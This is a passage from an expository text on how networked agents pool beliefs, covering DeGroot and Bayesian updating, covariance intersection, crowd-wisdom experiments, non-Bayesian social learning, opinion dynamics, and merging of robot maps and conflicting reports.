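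*Efficient Bayesian Learning in Social Networks with Gaussian Estimators* (Mossel, Olsman and Tamuz, 2010) proves that this method works on any network without loops. After *t* rounds, each agent has the average of all observations made within *t* links of it, so everyone has the pooled estimate once *t* reaches the greatest distance between any two agents. With loops, the same observation can reach an agent by several routes, which makes subtracting the overlap more complicated.

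### Exact Bayesian updating

Mossel and colleagues also give a procedure for networks with loops. It assumes that the agents start with independent, normally distributed observations of equal variance *σ*², have no other information about the quantity, and know the whole network. In each round, an agent does the following:

1. It works out how much each original observation contributes to each estimate it has heard. These contributions depend only on the network, so the agent can calculate them without knowing the observations. It puts them in a matrix *A*, with one row per estimate.
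2. It calculates how the errors in those estimates vary together, which is *C* = *σ*²*AA*ᵀ. If some estimates add nothing to the others, it drops them so that *C* has an inverse.
3. It combines the estimates, written as a column *r*, using the formula *x* = (**1**ᵀ*C*⁻¹*r*)/(**1**ᵀ*C*⁻¹**1**), where **1** is a column of ones. The variance of the new estimate is 1/(**1**ᵀ*C*⁻¹**1**).

The formula gives less weight, sometimes negative weight, to estimates that repeat others. In B's calculation above, the weights are 1/2 for A's estimate, 3/4 for C's and −1/4 for B's own reading. The DeGroot rule does not allow negative weights, so it cannot perform this subtraction.

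In a network of *N* agents where any two are at most *D* links apart, every agent reaches the pooled estimate within 2*ND* rounds. An agent's estimate changes only when it receives information it could not have calculated from earlier messages, which can happen at most *N* times. If an agent's estimate stays the same for 2*D* rounds, no estimate in the network will change again.

Each round requires inverting at most *N* matrices, none larger than *N* by *N*, which is easy for a computer unless the network is very large. Knowing the network is harder. If a link fails, an agent that doesn't know about it will have the wrong matrix *A* and subtract the wrong things.

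### Combining estimates when the overlap is unknown

Engineers often have to combine estimates without knowing how much evidence they share. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced *covariance intersection* for this purpose in 1997. For two estimates *x*₁ and *x*₂ of a single quantity, with variances *V*₁ and *V*₂, the rule is

1/*V* = *ω*/*V*₁ + (1 − *ω*)/*V*₂

*x* = *V*(*ω x*₁/*V*₁ + (1 − *ω*) *x*₂/*V*₂).

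One chooses *ω* between 0 and 1 to minimize the reported variance *V*. For several quantities at once, covariance matrices replace the variances, and one usually minimizes the trace or determinant of the combined matrix.

The variance *V* given by the rule is never too small, however the two errors are related, provided that *V*₁ and *V*₂ are not too small. The new estimate is a weighted average of the old ones, with weights *ωV*/*V*₁ and (1 − *ω*)*V*/*V*₂. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so the expected squared error is at most (*ωV*/*V*₁)*V*₁ + ((1 − *ω*)*V*/*V*₂)*V*₂, which equals *V*.

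The rule's drawback is that it ignores the benefit of independent evidence. If two estimates of one quantity each have a variance of 1, the rule reports a variance of 1, even when the estimates are independent and averaging them would reduce it to 1/2. If one estimate has a lower variance, the rule selects that one.

Covariance intersection is more useful when each estimate is precise in a different direction. Suppose one robot has located a cup with a variance of 1 from east to west and 9 from north to south, and another robot has the reverse. Covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 in each direction. If the robots knew their errors were independent, they could get 0.9.

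### How many sources does a group really have?

Sometimes one knows roughly how closely errors are related, even if their cause is unclear. Suppose *n* estimates have equal variance and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, which is zero or more. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent estimates. This follows from the formula of Mossel and colleagues, because equally correlated estimates should get equal weights, and the variance of their average is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times that of one estimate.

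If ten agents' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the group is equivalent to 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent sources. A hundred such agents are equivalent to about 3.26, and adding more can't raise the figure above 1/0.3, or about 3.33. At a correlation of 1, as when every sensor reads the same thermometer, the group is equivalent to one source. Tags would not reveal the shared source, because each sensor would give its reading a different tag.

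In this formula, *r* is the correlation between the agents' errors, not between their estimates. When agents estimate many different quantities well, their estimates rise and fall together because they all follow the truth. Measuring *r* therefore requires a set of questions with known answers.

### Agents that hold on to their first opinion

DeGroot agents keep no record of what they originally believed. In a model by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, each agent stays partly tied to its first opinion:

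*p*ᵢ(*t*) = *a*ᵢ × (weighted average of the beliefs at *t* − 1) + (1 − *a*ᵢ) × *p*ᵢ(0).

The number *a*ᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how open agent *i* is to influence. At 1 the agent follows the DeGroot rule, and at 0 it never changes its mind. If every *a*ᵢ is below 1, the beliefs settle at

*p* = (*I* − *AT*)⁻¹(*I* − *A*) *p*(0),

where *I* is the identity matrix and *A* is now a diagonal matrix of the *a*ᵢ.

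Agents in this model can disagree forever. For example, if two agents start at 20 and 30, listen only to each other, and have *a* = 1/2, they settle at 23.3 and 26.7.

This lasting disagreement can preserve useful information in the group, even when it makes individual agents less accurate. Take the original star with a very large number of agents, again with *a* = 1/2. Under the DeGroot rule, an outer agent's final belief has an error variance of 0.25, and so does the average of all the outer agents' final beliefs. When the agents hold on to their first opinions, the variance for an outer agent rises to about 0.51, but the variance for the average falls to 0.06. The average improves because the centre's observation makes up a quarter of it instead of half, and most of the outer agents' own errors cancel out.

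### Experiments on crowds of people

The difference between individual and collective error matters for interpreting a well-known experiment by Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. In the experiment, 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime. They estimated each answer five times and earned money for accuracy. They saw no one else's estimates for two questions, the group's average after each round for another two, and everyone's estimates for the last two.

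Seeing other estimates made the group's answers much less diverse without significantly reducing its collective error. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range of estimates, while the students became more confident. Someone who consulted such a group would see more agreement and certainty but get a combined estimate little better than before.

The individual students did improve, however. For any set of estimates,

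average squared error of individuals = squared error of the group's average + variance of the estimates.

If the variance falls and the group's error stays about the same, the average individual must get closer to the truth. The researchers measured all three quantities on a logarithmic scale because a few students gave enormous answers. Those answers also often made the average shown to students a poor guide. Switzerland had 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, but the ordinary average of the first estimates was 2,644. The geometric mean, which is much less sensitive to extreme answers, was 132.

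*The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) compared different networks directly. Online participants in groups of 40 estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal, the number of sweets in a jar or the percentage of people wearing hats. They answered once alone and then revised their answers twice. In 26 groups, people saw the average of their neighbours' answers before each revision. Everyone had four neighbours in 13 of these groups, and the other 13 had a star network. People in eight control groups revised without seeing any other answers.

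The table shows the error of the group's average, in standard deviations of the initial answers.

| Network | Before | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Four neighbours each | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Star, centre's answer on the side of the group's average towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Star, centre's answer on the side away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Control | 0.69 | 0.68 |

In the star networks, the group's beliefs moved toward the centre's, as the theory predicts, whether that made them more or less accurate. A group could not easily have fixed this by choosing a better centre, because accuracy on one kind of question barely predicted accuracy on another. The correlation was about 0.04 for questions about counts, calories and prices, and 0.03 for questions about percentages.

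The improvement in the networks without a centre is more surprising. If everyone had given the same weight to their own answer, the group's average would have stayed the same. But people with less accurate answers tended to revise them more, even after the researchers accounted for how far each person's answer was from their neighbours' answers. In a network where everyone has the same number of neighbours, a DeGroot agent's influence is proportional to 1/(1 − *w*), where *w* is the weight it gives its own belief. Someone who keeps 80% of their own belief has twice the influence of someone who keeps 60%. So if accurate people are more stubborn, the consensus moves towards the truth.

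The participants did not follow the DeGroot rule exactly. More than 80% of revisions ended at or between the person's previous answer and the neighbours' average. Among these revisions, the average weight people gave their own answer rose from 0.63 in the first revision to 0.74 in the second, whereas the DeGroot rule keeps it fixed.

Differences in people's initial estimates may help explain why experiments on social influence reach different conclusions. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four datasets with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of a centralized network depends on how the initial estimates are distributed. A network's shape alone is therefore not enough to predict whether communication will help.

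### Do people double count?

Brandts and colleagues tested persuasion bias more precisely, using the four-person network in the table of influence weights. Each participant received a noisy private number and estimated the value behind it over 16 rounds. Everyone could see a diagram of the network, so in principle they could have corrected for repetition. Of the 144 participants, 64 used this network, and the other 80 used a ring in which everyone should have equal influence.

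In the unequal network, the DeGroot rule predicts influence weights of 38%, 7%, 19% and 36%. The weights estimated from the final eight rounds were 36%, 7%, 22% and 34%. Participants in the ring gave the four private numbers roughly equal weight, as predicted. Estimates moved closer together in both networks, but no group reached exact agreement.

In contrast, another team had found that people in its network who listened to more others also had more influence. That would be a sensible adjustment, since such people have more information. Brandts and colleagues repeated the test on that network with 76 new participants, and their results again fitted persuasion bias better. It is unclear why the two teams' results differ.

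People vary in how well they reason about such networks. Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, ran experiments with 665 people in Indian villages and 350 students at a university in Mexico City. Participants received a private clue about which of two possibilities was true, then guessed repeatedly after seeing their neighbours' previous guesses. The researchers assumed that each person was either a Bayesian who did not know how the others reasoned or a DeGroot agent who followed the majority of the guesses they saw. Under this assumption, they estimated that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesian.

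The DeGroot rule also predicts how larger groups go wrong. In the experiments of *Learning in Canonical Networks*, people guessed repeatedly in three kinds of large network. Networks with a few highly connected "celebrities" were the most likely to sustain a wrong consensus, and networks divided into communities were the most likely to keep disagreeing.

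## Do simple rules find the truth if new observations keep arriving?

Agents that follow the DeGroot rule average the same initial evidence over and over, but robots and sensors usually keep observing. If each agent takes in new evidence before each round of averaging, even a small group with very unequal influence can become certain of the truth.

### Update, then average

Jadbabaie, Molavi and colleagues (2012), in *Non-Bayesian social learning*, analysed a rule with two steps. At each time step, an agent does the following:

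1. It makes a new private observation and updates its own belief by Bayes' rule.
2. It averages the result with its neighbours' beliefs from the previous time step, using fixed weights.

Suppose the world can be in state A, B or C, and the true state is B. Agent 1 cannot tell A from B, because its sensor reports only whether the state is C. Agent 2 cannot tell B from C, because its sensor reports only whether the state is A. Neither agent could identify B on its own. Each report is right 80% of the time. Both agents start with a probability of 1/3 for each state, and each gives equal weight to its own beliefs and the other's.

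Suppose both sensors are right in the first two steps. Agent 1's first report, "not C", raises A and B to 44% each and lowers C to 11%. Averaging this with agent 2's starting belief gives 39% for A, 39% for B and 22% for C. Agent 2 similarly reaches 22% for A and 39% each for B and C. In the second step, agent 1's own report again leaves A and B equal, but agent 2's belief now favours B over A. After averaging, agent 1 gives A 34%, B 43% and C 23%. It now favours B over A, although its own observations cannot distinguish them.

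Jadbabaie and colleagues proved that all agents learn the true state with probability 1 under four conditions:

- **A connected network.** Every agent's belief can reach every other agent, directly or through a chain.
- **Some weight on one's own evidence.** No agent ignores its new observations.
- **A prior that does not exclude the truth.** At least one agent starts with a positive probability for the true state.
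- **Joint identifiability.** For every false state, at least one agent's observations follow a different distribution from the one they follow in the true state.

The observations must also be independent over time, and each agent must know how likely its own observations are in each state. It does not need to know the shape of the network, how many agents there are or what the other agents' sensors measure.

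The proof first shows that every agent's forecasts of its own observations become correct. As long as agent 1 gives C a substantial probability, it expects too many reports of "C", so its belief in C must fall to zero. But half of agent 1's belief comes from agent 2, so agent 2's belief in C must also fall to zero. Agent 2's observations rule out A in the same way, which leaves B. In a larger network, each elimination spreads from neighbour to neighbour. In one of the paper's examples, each of seven agents in a ring can rule out only one of seven false states on its own, but all of them learn the truth.

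An early version of the proof required each agent to have a single kind of observation that was more likely under the truth than under any state the agent could rule out. Molavi and Jadbabaie (2011), in *On Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, showed that this was unnecessary, because some long enough sequence of observations always meets the same condition. Suppose a coin lands heads 1/3 of the time in the true state and 1/4 or 3/5 of the time in two false ones. Heads is most likely in the 3/5 state and tails in the 1/4 state, but the sequence heads, tails, tails is most likely in the true state.

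An example from Jadbabaie and colleagues shows what happens when a condition fails. One agent would be certain of the true state after a single observation if it were on its own, but it gives some weight to the belief of an uninformed agent that never listens to it. If that weight is 20% and the uninformed agent's belief in the true state stays at 50%, the informed agent's belief will be stuck at 90%.

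The second example repeats the problem of the two random bits at every step. Two agents each see a fair coin flip, and the coins always match in one state and always differ in the other. Each agent assigns the right probabilities to its own coin but never learns the state, however many flips it sees. Joint identifiability therefore requires that, for each false state, at least one agent's own observations count against it, even if the pooled observations already reveal the truth.

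### Multiplying beliefs instead of averaging them

In a common variant, agents exchange their updated beliefs and multiply them, with the weights as exponents. If *q*ⱼ(*θ*) is agent *j*'s belief in state *θ* after its new observation, and *T*ᵢⱼ is the weight that agent *i* gives to agent *j*, then agent *i*'s new belief in *θ* is proportional to

*q*₁(*θ*)^*T*ᵢ₁ × *q*₂(*θ*)^*T*ᵢ₂ × … × *q*ₙ(*θ*)^*T*ᵢₙ.

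*Foundations of non-Bayesian Social Learning* (Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie, 2015) derives rules of this form by assuming that agents make a single mistake, which it calls imperfect recall. They treat their neighbours' current beliefs as a complete summary of the available information, but otherwise reason as Bayesians.

The table shows the first step of the example under this rule, when both sensors are right.

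| Belief | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents at the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Agent 1 after its own report | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| Agent 2 after its own report | 11% | 44% | 44% |
| Both agents after multiplying | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Pooled belief | 17% | 67% | 17% |

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the agents' log-odds follow the DeGroot rule, with new evidence added at every step. Everyone's log-odds eventually include each piece of evidence multiplied by the influence weight of the agent that observed it. Repetition does not inflate confidence here, because the weights each agent assigns add up to 1.

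This gives a simple formula for the speed of learning, which Kayaalp, Bordignon and Sayed (2022), in *Social Opinion Formation and Decision Making Under Communication Trends*, take from earlier work. In the long run, the log-odds of a false state *θ* against the truth fall per step by

*s*₁*D*₁(*θ*) + *s*₂*D*₂(*θ*) + … + *s*ₙ*D*ₙ(*θ*).

Here *s*ᵢ is agent *i*'s influence weight. *D*ᵢ(*θ*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of agent *i*'s observations in the true state and in *θ*. It measures how much one of the agent's observations shifts the log-odds towards the truth on average, and it is zero if the agent cannot tell the two states apart. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and losing one nat divides a state's odds by about 2.72.

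In the example, a correct report divides a false state's odds against B by 4, and a wrong one multiplies them by 4. The log odds therefore fall by an average of (0.8 − 0.2) × ln 4 = 0.832 nats per report. Only agent 2 provides evidence against A, and only agent 1 against C. Each agent has an influence of 1/2, so the log odds of each false state fall by 0.416 nats per step on average. After ten steps with eight correct reports from each sensor, the odds of each false state against B are 1 to 64, and both agents give B a probability of 97%.

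The pooled belief would be 99.95%, because evidence moves its log-odds by 0.832 nats per step. With *n* agents of equal influence, the rule averages their evidence instead of adding it, so their log-odds grow 1/*n* as fast as the pooled belief's. The two agents still favour the same state as the pooled belief at every step. They are right more often than their stated probabilities suggest, and if they knew how the rule worked, they could recover the pooled odds by squaring their own.

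Averaging is much slower than multiplying in this example. Each false state eventually loses only about 0.05 nats per step, because the average of a large and a small probability stays close to half the large one, however small the other is. Kayaalp and colleagues also cite a more general result that agents learn faster by multiplying.

But if one agent gives the true state a probability of exactly zero under the multiplication rule, every product that includes its belief is also zero, and the whole network soon rules out the truth permanently. The averaging rule is less fragile because a single agent that considers the truth possible can lead all the others to consider it possible too.

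If the conditions hold, the network's shape cannot prevent learning under either rule, but it affects the speed. If the centre of a star network has half the influence and a useless sensor, agents using the multiplying rule learn half as fast as they would if the centre's sensor were as good as the others'. Jadbabaie and Molavi, in *Foundations of Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, found that when some agents have better information than others, learning is fastest if the best-informed are the most central. But if each agent has some information that the others need, learning is faster when those with the best observations are at the edge of the network.

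The example with three states shows why. Suppose agent 2's sensor is right 90% of the time, so its divergence is 1.758 nats. With equal influence, A loses 0.879 nats per step, but C still loses only 0.416, and the agents cannot be certain of B until both A and C are ruled out. Reducing agent 2's influence to 32% makes both states lose about 0.565 nats per step. The agent with the weaker sensor needs more influence because no other agent can rule out C.

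### Sharing a belief about one state only

Sending a complete belief takes a long message when there are thousands of states rather than three. *Social Learning with Partial Information Sharing* (Bordignon, Matta and Sayed, 2020) studies agents that want to check a single hypothesis, such as weather stations that need to know only whether it is sunny. Each agent sends only its belief in that hypothesis. The receiver divides the remaining probability equally among the other hypotheses, then multiplies beliefs as before. In the simplest version, agents also divide the remaining probability equally in their own beliefs before multiplying.

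The agents are in effect comparing the shared hypothesis with an equal blend of all the others. If the shared hypothesis is true, they become certain of it, provided that at least one agent can distinguish it from the blend. If it is false, they all become certain of it only if its influence-weighted divergence from the truth is smaller than the blend's.

Suppose the two agents share only their beliefs in A. With 80% sensors, A's divergence from the truth is 0.416 nats and the blend's is 0.096, so they correctly reject A. But if agent 2's sensor is right only 60% of the time, A's divergence falls to 0.041 while the blend's stays the same, and both agents become certain of A. Agent 1's reports are strong evidence against C. Because the agents lump B and C together, this evidence also counts against B, and it outweighs agent 2's weak evidence against A. If they shared their full beliefs, they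 would still learn that the state is B, although the evidence against A would grow by only 0.041 nats per step.

Agents can reduce this risk by keeping their own full beliefs and guessing only the missing parts of their neighbours' beliefs. In one of Bordignon and colleagues' simulations, ten agents that did this still became certain of a false hypothesis when each gave half the weight to its own beliefs. When each gave its own beliefs 90% of the weight, the agents judged every hypothesis correctly.

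*Memory-Aware Social Learning under Partial Information Sharing* (Cirillo, Bordignon and colleagues, 2023) improves the receiver's guess by dividing the remaining probability in proportion to the receiver's own current beliefs, instead of equally. Under mild conditions, belief in the shared hypothesis then always falls to zero if the hypothesis is false, and settles at 1/(1 + *ρ*) if it is true. Here *ρ* measures how much prior probability the agents gave to false states they cannot distinguish from the truth, relative to how much they gave to the truth.

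If the two agents share their beliefs in B, then *ρ* is 1 and both settle at 50% belief in B. Agent 1 remains undecided between A and B, and agent 2 between B and C. If B were false, their belief in it would have fallen to zero, so a lasting 50% shows that B is true. The agents can accept B whenever their belief in it stays above a threshold slightly below their starting belief of 1/3. This works for programmed agents that know the rule, but someone who read the 50% as an even chance that B is true would learn much less from it.

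In Kayaalp and colleagues' model, the topic changes at each step. All the agents share their beliefs in one randomly chosen hypothesis, and each fills in the rest of its neighbours' beliefs from its own. As long as every false hypothesis has some positive probability of being chosen, the agents learn the truth at the same long-run rate as if they shared everything, even if they never discuss the true hypothesis.

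Discussing only the true hypothesis can prevent learning under this rule. Suppose B is true. Agent 1 has ruled out C and gives A 90% and B 10%, while agent 2 has ruled out A and gives B 10% and C 90%. If they discuss only B, both announce 10% and neither ever changes its mind. If they discuss A instead, agent 2 announces a probability near zero, and agent 1 starts to abandon A. Although the agents can get stuck when they discuss only B, Kayaalp and colleagues proved that they never become certain of a falsehood.

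### Sharing random samples

In *Belief Samples Are All You Need For Social Learning* (JafariNodeh, Ajorlou and Jadbabaie, 2024), agents send only the name of one state. An agent that thinks B is 70% likely announces "B" with 70% probability and another state otherwise. Under an earlier rule, listeners averaged each announcement directly into their beliefs, so one random draw could move a belief a long way, and joint identifiability was no longer enough to guarantee learning.

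In JafariNodeh and colleagues' model, each listener instead counts how often each neighbour has named each state. The listener multiplies these frequencies by a private belief based only on its own observations, using the weights as exponents. All agents then learn the truth with probability 1, under much the same conditions as when they share full beliefs.

However, learning can be very slow. Agent 1 depends entirely on agent 2's announcements to separate A from B. The counts start at one, so even if agent 2 names B 10,000 times and never names A, the ratio of the counts is only 1 to 10,001. With a weight of 1/2 on agent 2, agent 1 takes the square root of this ratio, which gives A odds of about 1 to 100 against B. Agents that multiply full beliefs typically reach these odds in about 11 steps.

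### Agents that listen only to similar opinions

The rules so far use fixed weights. In the *bounded-confidence model* of Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, the weights change as opinions move. An opinion is a number between 0 and 1, and each agent averages all the opinions within a distance *ε* of its own. If *ε* is 0.2 and four agents start at 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, they form two pairs at 0.15 and 0.75 and never influence each other again. *A straightforward proof of the critical value in the Hegselmann-Krause model* (2024) shows that if *ε* is at least 1/2, the probability of consensus approaches 1 as the number of agents grows. But the agents receive no evidence from the world, so the value they agree on need not be close to the truth.

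Hegselmann and Krause (2006), in *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour*, added truth-seekers, whose opinions the truth attracts directly. A truth-seeker's new opinion is

*α* × truth + (1 − *α*) × average of the opinions within *ε*,

where *α* is the strength of the attraction. They proved that if every agent has some attraction to the truth, however small, all of them reach it under fairly weak conditions on how they exchange opinions. Under certain conditions, a single truth-seeker can lead everyone else there.

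But a truth-seeker can also move too fast for the others to follow. Suppose ten agents start at 0.5, the truth is 0.9, *ε* is 0.2 and only one agent is a truth-seeker. If *α* is 0.1, the truth-seeker moves to 0.54 in the first step. The others still listen to it, and the group's average distance from the truth shrinks by 1% per step. If *α* is 0.6, the truth-seeker moves to 0.74, which is out of the others' range. It then approaches 0.9 alone, while the other nine stay at 0.5 forever. In this example, the truth-seeker leads the group to the truth fastest if *α* is just under 0.5.

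Agents with no attraction to the truth can also start too far from anyone moving towards it to be influenced by them. But *On the Hegselmann-Krause conjecture in opinion dynamics* (2014) proves that, under mild assumptions, all truth-seekers converge to the truth, even while they listen to agents with no attraction to it.

These results assume much more than the earlier ones do about how agents get their evidence. A truth-seeker's opinion is pulled steadily and without error towards the right answer, whereas agents 1 and 2 get reports that are wrong a fifth of the time and can never distinguish all the states. The model is therefore more useful for showing how selective listening blocks the spread of knowledge than how agents acquire it.

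### When observations stop or the world changes

If observations stop, the two-step rule of Jadbabaie and colleagues becomes the DeGroot rule. The agents may still agree, but no new evidence corrects their remaining errors. Under the multiplying rule, if the two sensors fail after ten steps with eight correct reports each, both agents stay 97% confident, although their evidence justifies 99.95%.

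A changing world causes the opposite problem, because the agents have too much evidence about a state that has ended. Suppose B is true for 100 steps and the multiplying agents build up about 41.6 nats of evidence against A. If the state then changes to A, that total falls by 0.416 nats per step, so the agents need about another 100 steps to consider A and B equally likely, and they would need more if B had been true for longer.

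One remedy is to discount old evidence. If the agents shrink their log-odds by 10% before each new observation, their evidence against a false state levels off at around 4.2 nats, however long the world stays the same. After a change from B to A, they typically need only about seven steps to favour A. However, they no longer achieve truth learning, because their belief in the true state fluctuates around 97% and never approaches certainty. A smaller discount would allow more confidence but make them slower to notice a change, so the best discount depends on how often the world changes.

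## How are two models merged when their maps or vocabularies differ?

The rules so far assume that when one agent sends a belief about state A, the receiver knows which state that is. Robots that start in different rooms may not know this. If each measures positions from its own starting point, "a cup at (2, 2)" refers to a different place for each robot, and pooling their evidence would produce a confident belief that mixes up the two places. The agents first have to work out how to translate one model into the other.

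### Finding a common frame

*Geometric Multi-Session Map Merging with Learned Local Descriptors* (2025) describes map merging as the combination of separately built maps that have no known common frame of reference. The missing piece is a transformation, the rotation and shift that turn one robot's coordinates into the other's. Huang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SGM-SLAM*, find it as follows, for robots that carry cameras and laser scanners:

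1. Each robot sends its neighbours a list of the objects it has seen, with a label and a position for each.
2. The receiver looks for objects that are in both maps. It cannot compare positions directly, but the distance between two objects is the same in any frame.
3. It calculates the transformation that best lines up the matched objects.
4. It requests the laser scans that show those objects and uses them to refine the result.
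5. It adjusts its estimate of its own path, and of the neighbour's positions linked to it, to fit all the measurements as well as possible.

Suppose robot A's map has a table at (0, 0), a sofa at (4, 0) and a lamp at (0, 3), in metres. Robot B's map has a table at (10, 5), a sofa at (10, 9) and a lamp at (7, 5). In both maps, the table is 4 m from the sofa and 3 m from the lamp, and the sofa and lamp are 5 m apart. The maps fit if a point (*x*, *y*) in B's frame is (*y* − 5, 10 − *x*) in A's. A cup that only B has seen, at (8, 7), is therefore at (2, 2) in A's frame.

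When both maps contain many chairs and tables, there are many ways to match them. Huang and colleagues' method compares a pair of objects in one map with a pair in the other. If the labels correspond, the score is e^(−*μd*), where *d* is the difference between the distances separating the objects in each pair and *μ* sets how strict the comparison is. The best one-to-one matching has the highest total score. Finding it exactly is hard, so the method first allows partial matches, which turns the problem into an eigenvector calculation, and then rounds the result to whole matches.

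The method can work even when many labels are wrong. In one simulation, two maps had 35 and 32 objects, with 17 in common. With nine wrong labels, the method still found the transformation to within 2 m and 20 degrees in 95% of trials. With twelve, it succeeded in 55%, or 30% if the positions were also inaccurate. A robot can also send a probability for each possible label. *Semantic Visual Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2025) describes a system that treats two objects as more likely to be the same if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their label probabilities is low.

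### How one false match distorts the map

Suppose two robots have compasses, so their coordinate frames differ only by a shift, and the true shift is 10 m east. Four correct matches each imply a shift of 10 m. A fifth match wrongly pairs two identical chairs in different rooms and implies 20 m. The usual method, least squares, picks the shift with the smallest sum of squared errors. This is the average, 12 m, with a sum of 4 × 2² + 8² = 80, whereas the true shift has a sum of 100. Everything from the second robot's map ends up 2 m out of place, including the four correctly matched objects.

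The four correct matches agree with one another, and the fifth disagrees with all of them. One remedy is to find the largest set of mutually consistent matches and discard the rest. McGann and Kaess (2026) point out in *riMESA* that this set is likely, but not guaranteed, to be the true one if correct matches are reasonably common and false ones are random. In a building with identical floors, false matches can be consistent with one another. If six matches wrongly pair objects on the second floor with their counterparts on the third, and only four other matches are correct, the largest set is the false one. Finding the largest set is also NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast in every case, so practical systems approximate it.

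Another remedy is to limit the penalty for any one match. If each squared error counts for at most 1, a shift of 12 m has a total penalty of 5, compared with 1 for the true shift. However, the total penalty is flat far from the true shift, so an optimiser that starts with a poor guess may not find it. riMESA, McGann and Kaess's system for teams with unreliable radio links, starts with ordinary squared errors and introduces the limit gradually.

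### How accurate are merged maps?

Huang and colleagues tested their method on two recordings from a suburban campus and compared it with two versions of an existing system, Swarm-SLAM. The table shows the typical error in the robots' paths, in metres.

| Recording | SGM-SLAM | Swarm-SLAM, matching laser scans | Swarm-SLAM, matching images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors, two robots | 1.32 | 20.29 | 3.92 |
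| Indoors, three robots | 0.81 | 3.36 | 5.70 |

The outdoor paths overlapped little, which hurt laser scan matching, and the dim indoor lighting hurt image matching. SGM-SLAM's messages outdoors totaled about 5.6 megabytes, compared with about 1.6 gigabytes for the raw scans. The tests used only two recordings, and the team collected each robot's data separately and simulated the communication. The reference paths were reconstructed from camera images because GPS was not available.

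McGann and Kaess used a larger benchmark of 24 datasets built from real laser data. In one dataset, robots that ignored each other had an average error of 9.52 m. Robots that ran riMESA had an error of 2.58 m, and a central computer that knew which matches were correct had an error of 1.91 m. Another central computer filtered the matches by keeping the largest set in which every pair was consistent. Its error was 79.7 m, about eight times the error without merging. On a different dataset, the same filter had an error of 1.84 m and riMESA had 2.95 m, so a good result in one building is weak evidence that a filter is safe in another.

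In riMESA, when two robots communicate, they exchange their current estimates of the positions that appear in both their maps. Each robot then optimises its own map, with a growing penalty for differing from the exchanged estimates. The penalty brings the maps into agreement, but they are accurate only if the robots also discount false matches. McGann and Kaess do not prove that the procedure always converges.

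Sometimes the robots cannot find a transformation between their maps. In *DM$^3$-Nav* (2026), a navigation system for robot teams, they then keep using separate maps, which avoids the damage a bad merge would cause.

### Why two maps disagree

Once the maps share a frame, the remaining discrepancies have different causes and need different remedies.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The maps place one counter 10 cm apart | Average the positions, weighted by precision |
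| Stale information | A cup was on the counter at 9:00 and in the sink at 9:10 | Use the later observation |
| Mistaken identity | The robots saw two identical cups and treated them as one | Undo the match and keep both cups |
| Real conflict | The robots place one cup in different rooms at the same time | Look again, or weigh the reports by reliability |

Using the wrong remedy can create new errors. Averaging the two positions of the cup that moved would put it between the counter and the sink, where it has never been. Averaging two noisy estimates is also wrong if they share evidence, because it may count that evidence twice.

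The robots can first check whether the difference is small enough to be noise. If each position has a standard deviation of 10 cm along some axis, noise alone will make the two positions differ by more than 28 cm only 5% of the time. For a larger difference, the robots can compare the times of their observations and consider whether the object could have moved in between, as a cup might but a wall would not. They can also compare the positions of nearby objects. If only the cup's positions differ, the transformation is probably right, but if everything in the room is off by the same amount, the robots have probably matched the wrong room.

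When two reports really conflict, at least one is false. A sensor may have failed, or a robot that runs on a language model may have reported an object that doesn't exist.

### Merging reports that contradict each other

Some conflicting statements cannot be averaged. Logicians represent each agent's report as the set of states it allows, and add constraints that any answer must satisfy. In Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez's framework, if the reports and constraints are compatible, the merged belief is the set of states that satisfy all of them. Otherwise, a merging rule selects the states closest to the reports from those that satisfy the constraints. One common measure of distance is the number of facts that would have to change.

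Suppose a lamp is lit exactly when the power is on and the bulb works, and three robots report as follows.

| Robot | Is the power on? | Does the bulb work? | Is the lamp lit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |

A majority vote on each question gives a working bulb, power and an unlit lamp, which is impossible. A merging rule instead selects whichever of the four possible states have the smallest total distance to the three reports. That distance is 4 for each state that a robot reported and 5 for the state in which both the power and the bulb have failed. The three reported states tie, so the rule avoids the contradiction but gives a less precise answer, which is only that the power and the bulb have not both failed.

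Another rule minimizes the largest distance between the merged result and any one report. Suppose 99 robots report that everything works and one reports that both the power and the bulb have failed. The merged result is that exactly one of them has failed, which no robot reported. This rule might produce a fair compromise between people's goals, but it is poorly suited to finding out whether the bulb works.

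Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2010), in *The Epistemic View of Belief Merging*, asked when merging finds the truth. They extended Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority of independent voters who are each right more than half the time becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. Some merging rules have a similar property and others do not. For example, the rule that picks the state allowed by the most reports becomes almost certain to find the truth as the number of agents grows, if the agents err independently and each report is more likely, by some fixed margin, to allow the true state than any particular false one.

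The most popular answer can be reliable even when each agent is usually wrong. Suppose a cup is in one of three rooms, and each robot independently names the right room with probability 40% and each wrong room with probability 30%. The most popular answer among 1,000 robots is then wrong about once in 7,000 cases. But if a mirror leads 60% of the robots to name the same wrong room, adding robots makes the most popular answer more likely to be wrong. The rule that minimizes the largest distance fails because it ignores how many agents support each answer.

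### Agreeing on names

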